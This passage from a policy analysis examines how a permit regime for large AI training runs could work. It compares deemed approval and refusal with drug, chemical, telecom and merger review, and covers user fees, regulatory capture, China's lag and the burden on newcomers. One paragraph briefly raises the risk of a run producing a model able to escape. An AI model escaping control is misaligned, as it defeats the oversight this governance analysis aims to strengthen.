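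A regulator's questions to an applicant often pause the review deadline. In Malaysia's reviews of new drugs in 2017, the regulator took a median of 166 days and applicants took a median of 131 days to answer its questions, according to *An Evaluation of Malaysian Regulatory Process for New Active Substances*. A law that counted only the regulator's days would have left out more than 40% of the wait, although this is an approximation because medians don't add up exactly. Of 26 applications, 17 went through four or five rounds of review. The regulator considered a limit of five rounds and six months of total answering time, after which it would reject the application.

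US rules on mobile-phone masts are meant to stop local governments from prolonging their reviews. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reasonable periods of time to act on siting applications* counts any mandatory pre-application period as part of the review time, so a city can't gain time by requiring a preliminary meeting. Under the original rules, a city could automatically pause the review period over an incomplete application only in the first 30 days. RCR Wireless reported that local governments objected because they sometimes need information from bodies they can't hurry, such as the Federal Aviation Administration. A permit authority for AI training could have the same trouble if it needed an intelligence agency to assess a data centre's security, so the deadline would have to bind that agency too.

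### Where silence lets the applicant go ahead

Clinical trials are the best-known example of deemed approval for something dangerous. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA clears the trial sooner or orders a "clinical hold". This process meets all three conditions for a permit, because the company can't lawfully start the trial before the application takes effect and the FDA can refuse.

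The 30-day default has not made the review a formality. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 applications to test plant-based drugs, up to 2020. At the first 30-day decision, the FDA found 69% of the cancer applications and 58% of the others safe to proceed. About a quarter of each group ended in a hold or withdrawal. Plant products vary from batch to batch and may raise more questions than ordinary drugs, so these percentages may not apply to all trials.

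After the FDA puts a trial on hold, it must reply within 30 days of receiving the company's complete response to its concerns. The trial can't proceed until the FDA agrees, even if the agency misses that deadline. A company that gets a hold on day 30 and takes 45 days to answer could therefore wait 30 + 45 + 30 = 105 days, and longer if the FDA still isn't satisfied.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirement for an IND*, trials without the patients' informed consent, mostly in emergency medicine, need written authorisation before they can begin. The FDA still has 30 days to decide, but if it misses that deadline, the trial can't begin. Some commenters on the FDA's rules wanted companies to have a hearing before some holds took effect. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that hold procedures have to suit a system that gives reviewers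 little time.

Merger review works in a similar way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and typically wait 30 days. If an agency sends a "second request" for documents, the companies must wait until both have substantially complied, and then another 30 days. After that, they may complete the deal unless the agency takes action. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* counts second requests in 41 of 1,944 eligible deals, or 2.1%. The other 98% could go ahead when the first waiting period ended, or sooner.

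The agencies can also end the first period early, but how often they do so has varied widely. They granted 1,107 of 1,507 requests for early termination in fiscal year 2019, none of 780 in 2023, and 265 of 911 in 2025. A deadline limits how long applicants wait, but if the authority never decides early, all of them have to wait the full period.

Congress introduced the waiting period for mergers in 1976 because courts were reluctant to undo completed ones. Copied model weights pose a similar problem, because nobody can recall them. The penalty for closing a deal early is up to $53,088 a day. A penalty of that size would not deter the developer from earlier sections, whose 25,000 idle chips cost it $1.2 million a day, about 23 times as much.

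### Where silence leaves the applicant waiting

Rules on phone masts attach two consequences to a missed deadline. In 2009 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave local governments 90 days to decide on equipment for an existing structure and 150 days for a new site. Next TV's *FCC Adopts Shot Clock On Wireless Tower Siting* noted that a company could go to court if the deadline passed, but that its application would not count as granted. The local government could still argue that the delay was reasonable in that case. The FCC (2018) later gave companies a stronger legal argument for small antennas by presuming that a missed deadline is an unlawful barrier to service.

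Under a 2012 law, modest changes to an existing mast are instead approved by default. If the local government hasn't decided within 60 days, excluding any time the clock is stopped, the request is "deemed granted" once the company notifies the government in writing. The difference makes sense because replacing an antenna on an existing mast can do much less harm than putting a new mast in the wrong place.

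The EPA has a deadline for reviewing new chemicals but faces almost no consequence for missing it. Before 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act required a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical, and the company could then start if the agency took no action. In 2016, Congress barred companies from making a new chemical until the EPA formally decides on its risk. The limit is still 90 days. If the agency misses it, the U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control* (2016) requires it to refund the company's fee, but the agency must still decide, and the company must wait until it does.

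GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished less than 10% of these reviews within 90 days. Depending on the year, between 53% and 90% took more than 180 days, and a tenth of the notices filed in 2018 were still open in May 2022. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counts 416 of 453 pending chemicals past the deadline in May 2026, and 307 stalled for more than a year. The council is an industry lobby, and a count of pending cases overrepresents slow ones, but its figures are consistent with GAO's.

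The EPA doesn't think it missed most of these deadlines, because its rules let a company "voluntarily" suspend the review period. Officials told GAO that they had obtained a suspension in almost every late case. A company that refused would risk a hurried decision against it. The refund has therefore had little effect. When the EPA set its fees, it expected to give about 11 full refunds a year on 216 notices, at a total cost of about $315,000, according to figures in the National Law Review.

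### What approval by default does to decisions

Few studies isolate the effect of deemed approval, but the 2016 change in chemicals law comes close to a natural experiment. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency had made formal decisions on only about 20% of new chemicals before then and "dropped" the other 80%, which could then go on sale. Of the 2,267 reviews it completed under the new law up to April 2025, 34% ended in approval without restrictions and 44% in approval with restrictions. The EPA blocked 1%, and companies withdrew the rest.

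This suggests that approval by default used to let through many chemicals that officials would have restricted if they had been required to decide. It doesn't prove that those chemicals were dangerous, because Congress changed the legal test at the same time, and the results since then have depended heavily on who was applying it. Under the same statute, the share of decided cases that the EPA approved without restrictions fell from 77% in 2019 to 19% in 2023.

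EPA reviews clearly became slower after companies lost the right to proceed when the agency missed its deadline. But the number of formal decisions the EPA had to make also rose about fivefold while its budget requests stayed roughly level for six years, so the loss of approval by default can't explain all of the slowdown. Companies also filed fewer notices, 192 in 2024 compared with 450 in 2017, perhaps partly because of the delays.

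Deemed approval may lead to more refusals near the deadline, because a reviewer who needs ten more days and can't have them has a good reason to say no. In the study of plant-based drugs, missing information was one reason for holds and withdrawals, so some holds probably served as requests for more time. Such a hold is better than approving an application nobody has read, but it means the share of applications decided on time overstates how many applicants got a final answer.

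### A 60-day limit for training permits

Suppose a law gives the authority 60 days to decide on a training permit, and the authority does not respond in time. If the law treats silence as approval (deemed approval), the developer may start on day 61. If it treats silence as refusal (deemed refusal), the developer has to apply again and waits 120 days in total if the authority approves the second application on the last day allowed. Even under deemed approval, the wait grows to 150 days if the authority pauses the deadline twice for 45 days each.

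| Rule | Wait | Review delay (D) if 60 days of preparation remain | Cost of idle chips if no preparation remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | 60 days | 0 | $72 million |
| Deemed refusal, approved on the second try | 120 days | 60 days | $144 million |
| Deemed approval, clock stopped twice | 150 days | 90 days | $180 million |
| Deemed refusal, clock stopped twice, approved on the second try | 210 days | 150 days | $252 million |

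The rule on stopping the clock can therefore matter more than the choice between approval and refusal. If each stop lasts only until the developer answers, and the developer takes ten days, the wait in the third row falls from 150 days to 80. If the authority can stop the clock indefinitely, the 60-day limit does little to restrict the total wait.

Deemed refusal also sets no upper limit on the wait if the authority keeps missing its deadline. If each application, including resubmissions, had a 50% chance of being decided in time, developers would wait 120 days on average. At the EPA's rate of 10%, they would wait an average of 600 days.

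### Whether silence should authorise a run

The argument for deemed approval is that it limits the delay, because an authority that misses its deadline loses the chance to block the run. A developer can book its chips for a fixed date, and officials who want to stop a run have to refuse the permit and give reasons that a court can examine. This would help most when the delay is political, as it was with the export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip. A deadline that officials could miss without consequence would not have helped Nvidia much.

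The case against approval by default is that an authority is most likely to run out of time on difficult applications, such as those for a much larger run or a new training method. It would also approve the most runs by default when it was busiest. If it received 20 applications a year and could decide 12, as in an earlier example, eight runs a year would start without a completed review. Developers might file long applications at the same time as their competitors to make the authority miss its deadlines.

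The disagreement depends on how much damage a catastrophe would do and how much a longer review would lower its probability. By a rough calculation, another 30 days of waiting costs the developer $36 million in idle chips. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the extra time is worth it as long as it lowers the probability by more than about 1 in 28,000. If the worst plausible outcome is $1 billion of damage, the extra time has to lower the probability by about 1 in 28, which is a large reduction to expect from one more month of review. In both cases, reviewers have to spend the month examining the run rather than leaving it in a longer queue.

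Clinical trials are only a partial precedent for approval by default. Early trials usually involve few people, and the FDA can stop one that is going badly, so a mistaken approval does limited harm. The harm would also be limited for a training run that closely resembles an earlier one, but it could be much greater for a run that might produce a model able to escape or to help with a biological weapon. A law should require explicit approval for those runs. Supporters of approval by default could fairly reply that this leaves the most valuable runs with no protection if the authority never decides. A right to sue would provide some protection, since a judge could set a deadline for the authority's decision without approving the run.

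### Compromises

**Automatic approval for low-risk applications.** A law could approve a run automatically when the agency misses its deadline, provided that inspectors had recently approved the data centre, the run was no more than twice the size of one already approved, and the model got no new access to outside systems. Suppose 14 of 20 applications qualify and need 1,000 hours of work each, while the other six need 4,000 each. The total is 38,000 hours, compared with 80,000 if all 20 needed 4,000. The agency with 30 reviewers described earlier could complete the 38,000 hours in a year.

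Developers would try to fit their runs into the faster category, so its limits have to be easy to check. The EPA has a 30-day review for chemicals made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year, but excludes some hazardous groups, such as PFAS, at any quantity. A regulator would also need enough staff to meet the shorter deadline. The EPA's 30-day review developed a backlog, and the agency had to set up a special team when 79 applications were waiting.

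The authority could extend the 60 days once, by 30, if it published its reasons, which would cap the wait at 90 days. Chemicals law has a similar provision, under which the EPA may extend a review for good cause by up to 90 days in total, and companies can challenge the extension in court. But GAO found that the agency had used this power only once since 2016, during a government shutdown, because voluntary suspensions were available and needed no public explanation. The cap would therefore work only if the law also closed off easier ways of pausing a review. A House draft from January 2026 tries to do some of this for chemicals by making it harder for the EPA to ask for more time (Borst 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*) and requiring it to explain each missed deadline (JD Supra, *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA*).

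**Approval by default for the first part of a run.** If the authority missed its deadline, the developer could be allowed to complete up to half of the planned computation, but would need an explicit decision to go further. For the run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 116 days, this would give the authority another 58 days after the deadline, or 118 in all, without leaving any chips idle during the extra time. The authority would also have a partly trained model to test. Inspectors would still have to explicitly approve the developer's security before training began, because of the risk of theft.

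## Fees from applicants and the speed of review

A user fee is a charge on applicants that pays for the review of their applications. It lets an agency hire more reviewers as its caseload grows, without competing with other public programs for funding. The FDA has charged drug companies such fees since the early 1990s, and researchers have studied their effects on the speed of review and on drug safety.

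A fee adds capacity only if the agency keeps the money and the legislature doesn't cut its other funding to match. US drug law tries to ensure both. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency can spend the fees only on drug review, and its staff record their hours so that the fees don't pay for other work. The agency also can't collect fees in any year when it spends less tax money on drug review than it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The minimum for fiscal year 2025 was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million.

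### How fees changed drug review

The average drug review took 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Critics at the time complained more about the wait than about refusals. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies paid for more reviewers and the FDA accepted performance goals in return.

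The goals required the FDA to decide nine out of ten applications on time, which left some room for difficult cases. It had six months for a priority drug, meaning one that would significantly improve on existing treatments, and 12 months for a standard drug. After 1997, the standard deadline was shortened to ten months. Missing a deadline did not approve the drug, as it would under deemed approval, but a poor record could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

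The fee for a drug application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996 (Olson, *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*). For fiscal year 2027, it is $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and half that for one without (FDA, *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*). Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each eligible approved drug. In 2025, fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion cost of drug review.

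Reviews became much faster, and the average review time fell to 19 months by 2001. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the median time from application to approval fell from 19.1 months in 1993 to 8.5 months in 2015, according to an FDA analysis cited by POGO, a Washington watchdog group.

### Extra staff and deadlines

The act introduced both money and deadlines, so a comparison of review times before and after 1992 can't separate their effects. Olson reported a 50% increase in the speed of review and credited the fee programme as a whole. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) looked at staff numbers, using 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from fees or taxes.

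Federal money had already been increasing staff rapidly for about five years before the act, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). The researchers therefore attributed the faster approvals to this long rise in staff, not to any particular feature of the act.

The estimate can't hold for unlimited hiring, though. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. At 3.3 months saved per 100 employees added, that growth would have cut reviews by about 45 months, which is longer than the average review in 1991. Either each extra employee helped less as the centre grew, or part of the estimated effect came from other improvements in the same years.

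Deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month, controlling for staff numbers. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and 12 times as likely as in month eight. There was no such peak in month six before the act.

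This is good evidence that reviewers worked to the deadline, but it doesn't show how much time deadlines saved on average. Reviewers may have hurried some decisions and left others until the last month because the deadline allowed it. Based on the 2003 study, a permit agency has more reason to expect faster reviews from hiring staff than from deadlines alone.

### Safety problems after approval

Reviewers who hurry to meet a deadline may miss risks. An earlier Carpenter study, published in March 2008, found that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. His corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the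 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Those percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so four or five missing warnings could change the comparison a great deal, depending on which group they belonged to.

Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs and adjusting for each drug's novelty, the disease it treated and its maker's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If 5% of other drugs received a warning, about 15% of those approved near the deadline would. The researchers suggested that reviewers had too little time at the end to discuss labels and plans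 for managing risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the data and obvious omitted factors, and after correcting for both they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. One such factor could be difficulty, since a drug with worrying side effects may take longer to review and be riskier however long the review lasts. The FDA, where Nardinelli was an economist, had an interest in the result, but that doesn't make the statistical objections wrong.

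Evidence on the whole programme is also disputed. Wolfe's *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?* (2014) discusses a study that found more black-box warnings and safety withdrawals after the approval process changed. Responding to a report by Congress's auditors, the FDA had earlier denied any "real" increase in withdrawals, according to Pink Sheet's *Rx Approval Times Depend On Amount, Not Source, Of FDA Funds* (2003). Comparisons over time are weaker than comparisons around a deadline, because the drugs and the monitoring of side effects also changed.

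The link between deadlines and harm is plausible but unproven, and none of these studies shows that extra reviewers make decisions less safe. A permit law could use fees to hire staff and allow more time for unusual training runs, and it would still keep most of the benefit found in 2003.

### A fee for training permits

An office of 200 specialists that reviewed 20 applications a year would have ten staff-years for each one. If each specialist spent 1,600 hours a year on reviews, that would be 16,000 hours per application, four times the 4,000 assumed in the earlier staffing example. The extra capacity would allow for harder cases, inspections and busy periods.

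The cost depends mainly on pay. The table uses three figures for the yearly cost of a specialist, including overheads. The lowest is the cost of FDA drug review divided by its 5,153 full-time equivalent staff. The middle figure comes from the Institute for Progress's budget estimates for CAISI, and the highest is an assumption about what it might take to compete with AI companies for staff.

| Yearly cost per specialist | Cost of the office | Fee per run | Share of a $140 million run | Days of idle chips at the same cost |
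|---|---|---|---|---|
| $341,000 | $68 million | $3.4 million | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| $454,000 | $91 million | $4.5 million | 3.2% | 3.8 |
| $1 million | $200 million | $10 million | 7.1% | 8.3 |

The last two columns use the example run from earlier sections, on 25,000 chips rented for $1.2 million a day. Even the $10 million fee would be worth paying if it shortened an idle wait by nine days. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, so the same fee would equal the cost of about two days of waiting.

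These figures assume that the developer rents its chips and has no other use for them. If it could recover half their value by running experiments or serving customers, the wait would cost $600,000 a day and the break-even point would be 17 days. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the equipment still loses value. If each chip and its share of the data centre together cost $50,000 and last four years, 25,000 chips lose about $860,000 in value a day. None of these figures includes sales lost because the new model arrives late.

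Fees could save developers far more if the agency already had a queue. In the earlier example, 30 reviewers faced 11 applications a year and the average wait was 12 months. By the same formula, doubling the staff would cut the wait to about four weeks. At $1 million per reviewer, the extra staff would cost $2.7 million per application. The real gain would probably be smaller with so few applicants, but even a tenth of the calculated reduction would save 34 days, worth $40 million to a developer with 25,000 idle chips.

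Charging only for applications would make the budget unstable. If developers filed 10 applications instead of 20, the office would have to double the fee or lose half its income. The FDA avoids most of this problem by planning to collect 80% of its fee revenue from annual charges on approved drugs. In fiscal year 2024, its application fees were 25% below the estimate, but its total fees were only 0.12% below.

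A permit office that costs $200 million a year could charge ten large developers $16 million each annually and collect the remaining $40 million through application fees of $2 million. If applications halved, the office would lose only 10% of its income. A flat annual fee would be hard on new companies, but the legislature could scale it to spending on computing or waive it for a small firm's first application, as the FDA can with its application fee.

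### Dependence on the companies that pay

An agency that gets its budget from a few companies may come to serve them. POGO quotes Theresa Mullin, who led the FDA's negotiating team, explaining that a fee should benefit those who pay it "in a way that exceeds the benefit to the general public". An agency that sees applicants as customers may find it harder to refuse them, even if, as supporters could say, Mullin was describing the faster service that the companies were paying for.

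The danger would be greater in AI because so few companies would pay the fees. The FDA collected annual fees on 2,781 drug products in 2025. If one AI developer filed five of the 20 permit applications and the office were funded entirely by application fees, that developer would pay for 50 of the 200 specialists. If it threatened to train abroad, it would also be threatening those specialists' jobs.

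Several rules would reduce this influence:

- The legislature sets the fee by a formula, so officials can't negotiate it with an applicant.
- Every large developer pays an annual levy whether or not it applies for a permit, so it can't punish the office by withholding applications.
- The application fee is due on filing and is the same whether the office approves or refuses the run.

The drug system has versions of all three. Its performance goals also count all decisions, whether or not they are approvals. FDA's preliminary figures show that 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in fiscal year 2024 won approval in the first round of review, so the agency evidently still turns down many paying applicants, at least at first.

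However, these rules protect individual decisions better than they protect the agency as a whole. The drug fee law expires every five years, and the current version ends on 30 September 2027. According to BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group, officials prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as past deadlines approached. The FDA's reserves at the end of 2025 would have lasted about 11.5 weeks. The FDA therefore has a strong incentive to keep the industry's support for renewal.

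A permit law could make the levy permanent and let the legislature set the performance goals without negotiating them with developers. Funding the office from taxes would make it even less dependent on them. Mark Fendrick, one of the researchers behind the 2003 study, suggested other ways to fund reviewers to address worries about conflicts of interest. The study found that the source of the money made little difference to speed, so the choice between a levy and taxes should depend mainly on who ought to pay and whether Congress would keep funding the office from taxes.

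### Hiring the experts

Even with enough money, an agency can't hire experienced reviewers quickly. The current drug programme provides for 352 new positions over five years, or about 70 a year. At that pace, a permit office would need almost three years to fill 200 posts. In 2025, the FDA's main drug centre filled only one of four reviewer posts created to handle extra applications, while the agency's unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million. The government was cutting staff at its health agencies that year, so this doesn't prove that there were too few candidates, but it does show that fees alone weren't enough to fill the posts.

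The shortage would probably be worse for AI because many of the people who understand frontier training already work for the companies that would apply. The law would need to exempt the office from ordinary federal pay scales and set rules on whether staff could own shares in former employers or return to work for them. If 50 of the 200 specialists came from one developer and couldn't review its applications for two years, 150 would be left to review them, and those 150 might not include the people who best understood that developer's methods.

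A legislature could start the annual levy two years before permits became compulsory. The office could then hire its first reviewers and train them on voluntary inspections before any developer had to wait for a permit decision.

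## Rivals, new entrants and other countries

A permit law directly slows only the developers that have to obey it. Those companies may move their training abroad, and developers the law doesn't cover may catch up, so the law would delay the world's most capable models less than it delays the companies it covers. It could also protect those companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply.

### Moving the run abroad

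The developer with 25,000 rented chips would lose $108 million if it waited 90 days and had no other use for them. If chips in another country cost 20% more, moving its $140 million run there would add $28 million, so leaving would save it $80 million. It may be able to find enough chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of excess computing capacity in Asia, after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

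A permit law could remove most of this incentive by covering any large run by an American company, its subsidiaries or its contractors, wherever the chips are. The government could also make export licences for chips conditional on the data centre refusing large runs without permits. The tighter rental rules suggest that such conditions can work abroad, since Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. A company could still move its headquarters, but it would need American permission to take the best chips with it.

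### How large the lead is

American developers have made every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI separately estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the leading closed ones from January to May 2026. The best open-weight models in that period were Chinese, so the two estimates largely cover the same companies.

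The four-month figure is a low estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it did better in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year.

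Even these figures may be too low, because companies with closed models don't always release their best ones, and open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, the outside services that host open models for private tests may make those models look worse than they are.

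For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on a simulated 32-step attack it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI warns against applying these results to other capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

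The lead also looks different from month to month. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In Tom's Hardware's view, chip rules and better defences against distillation could widen China's lag to nine months.

### If only American companies wait

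If permits delay the start of every American run by the same amount, as in the simple lag case, and other countries carry on as before, the world's best model will be late by that amount or by the length of the American lead, whichever is shorter.

| American delay | Four-month lead: frontier late by | Who then leads | Seven-month lead: frontier late by | Who then leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | US, by 1 month | 3 months | US, by 4 months |
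| 6 months | 4 months | Others, by 2 months | 6 months | US, by 1 month |
| 12 months | 4 months | Others, by 8 months | 7 months | Others, by 5 months |

If American companies had a four-month lead, foreign rivals would catch up four months into a one-year delay, and the remaining eight months would hold back the American companies without slowing the frontier. Whether they would keep their lead through a six-month delay depends on which of Epoch AI's figures one uses.

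A delay that recurs with each generation is harder to sustain. If a three-month review lengthens the time between generations from six months to nine, American developers lose one month of progress in every three. A seven-month lead would then last 21 months, and a four-month lead would last a year. If half of normal progress continued during each review, the leads would last twice as long.

### Why this sum can mislead

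The calculation assumes followers would keep their pace if the leaders slowed, but followers learn a great deal from leaders. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. Even without distillation, it's easier to build something once a competitor has shown that it works.

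Let D be the American delay, L the lead, and s the share of the delay that passes on to followers. The frontier is then late by the smaller of

D and L + sD.

If s is one half, a 12-month American delay sets the frontier back ten months when the American lead is four months, and the full 12 months when the lead is seven months. Nobody has measured s. It is probably low at first, because followers can still learn from American models already on the market, and higher once they have caught up with those models.

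The calculation also leaves out chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower can still get close to a known result with much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, an eleventh of its speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored about 2 points lower. This doesn't show that a follower could have got there first, because a developer without a known result to follow may need chips for many more failed experiments.

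### Would a permit hand the lead to China?

The case against a national permit is strongest if one assumes that AI will soon speed up AI research. A lead of a few months could then become much larger, and a country that lost it might never get it back. Amodei wants to slow AI development, but in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* adds that whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI.

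A Chinese lead could also undo the safety benefit of the permit. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. If one of them overtook American companies while they waited for permits and published a dangerous model, anyone could download it and remove its safeguards, and the US would have given up its lead without avoiding the danger.

The main reply is that China lacks the chips to take advantage of a short American delay. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, considers several supposed Chinese advantages and finds most of them weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, for example, but electricity can't replace advanced chips and memory. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian also complains that people in Washington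 who want a larger lead before slowing down can't say how large a lead would be enough, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit.

This argument is persuasive for a delay of a few months, but less so for a permit law that lasts many years, because Chinese companies could use that time to replace American technology. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. The US would have to maintain effective restrictions on both chip exports and the rental of chips through cloud services.

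A permit could protect the lead in one way, by requiring a security inspection. If a Chinese spy copied the weights of the best American model, most of a seven-month lead could disappear immediately. An inspection that prevented this might justify a three-month delay, unless a standing security rule could do the same.

### Reciprocal limits and the talks since September

If China delayed large runs for as long as the US did, the American lead would matter much less. The two governments have started to talk about AI but have announced no limits on training.

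On 25 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China also announced both, but called the dialogue an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements. The next exchange was due by the end of November.

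Describing American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could eventually help with a permit agreement, since each country would need to trust the other's inspectors, but sharing test methods doesn't oblige anyone to wait for the results.

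Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which is too vague to count as a limit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

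Trump had told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His government had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting. Those restrictions give the US more time to slow down on its own, but they may make China less willing to slow down too. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

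Even if China agreed to require permits, it would need a different threshold. A shared threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have covered Kimi K2.5, which was trained with about a seventeenth of that. Newer Chinese models may be larger, but if China had signed such an agreement early in 2026, its companies would hardly have had to change what they did. A threshold based on capability would be fairer, but harder to check before training.

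### Large companies and newcomers

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI. Critics have suspected ever since that large laboratories favour licensing because it would protect them from competition.

Permits could put newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose that security, safety cases and applications cost $20 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 14% of the cost of a newcomer's only training run, if the run costs $140 million, but 1% of the training budget of a company that spends $2 billion a year. Waiting adds to the difference. If the chips reserved for a run are worth $108 million over a 90-day review, a newcomer with no product loses the full amount, while an established company that recovers 80% of it by serving customers loses about $22 million.

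The companies' 2026 proposals only partly fit the suspicion that companies want licensing as a barrier to entry. None of the proposals described in earlier sections would require an official permit before every run, and Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on officials. A company that wanted to keep out rivals would presumably ask for a more powerful regulator.

Amodei's proposed power to block training and OpenAI's capability thresholds are closer to a permit. Both would apply first to the company with the most capable model, often Anthropic or OpenAI. But these two companies have already paid for much of the monitoring and containment that such rules would require, so they could comply sooner than a newcomer. Chip controls and defences against distillation probably protect Anthropic and OpenAI more directly, because they hold back the cheapest competitors. Both measures also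 have a real security purpose, so a company's support for them is weak evidence of its motives.

Supporters of permits reply that a cost floor, such as the $100 million in SB 1047, exempts small firms. The floor would exempt nearly all AI companies, but it wouldn't help one trying to catch up with the leaders. At the prices in the example, $99 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a challenger would need its first permit at about the time it became a serious competitor. The FRONTIER Act's revenue test would exempt some of these challengers.

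A higher threshold therefore protects newcomers but leaves more developers free to catch up while the leaders wait for permits. Officials could instead make compliance cheaper. If a cloud company had its data centre inspected once, a newcomer that rented chips there could reuse the findings and apply only for approval of its training plan. A firm review deadline would help newcomers most, because they have the least other work to run on their chips during a review.

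### When one country's permit would slow the frontier

Permits would delay the world's best models only if the country requiring them were home to the leading developers, which for now means the US. If France required permits, it might greatly delay French companies without delaying the best models.

To stay ahead, the US also could not delay its runs by more than its lead plus whatever delay this caused its followers. With a seven-month lead, and followers delayed by half as much as the US, it could postpone its runs once by up to 14 months before anyone overtook it. If a three-month review held up every generation of models, the same lead would last three and a half years, assuming no useful work continued during the waits. The government would need to keep measuring the lead, and either shorten the reviews or reach an agreement with China before the lead ran out.

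These figures hold only if the law applies to American companies abroad, chip controls keep followers from training much larger models, and nobody steals the leading models' weights. If the chip controls failed and the lead fell to two months, a single three-month review could erase it unless followers also slowed by at least a month.

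## Whether a permit law is likely to pass

The United States probably won't require training permits before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. Milder laws have a better chance, especially ones that require testing or let the government block the release of a dangerous model.

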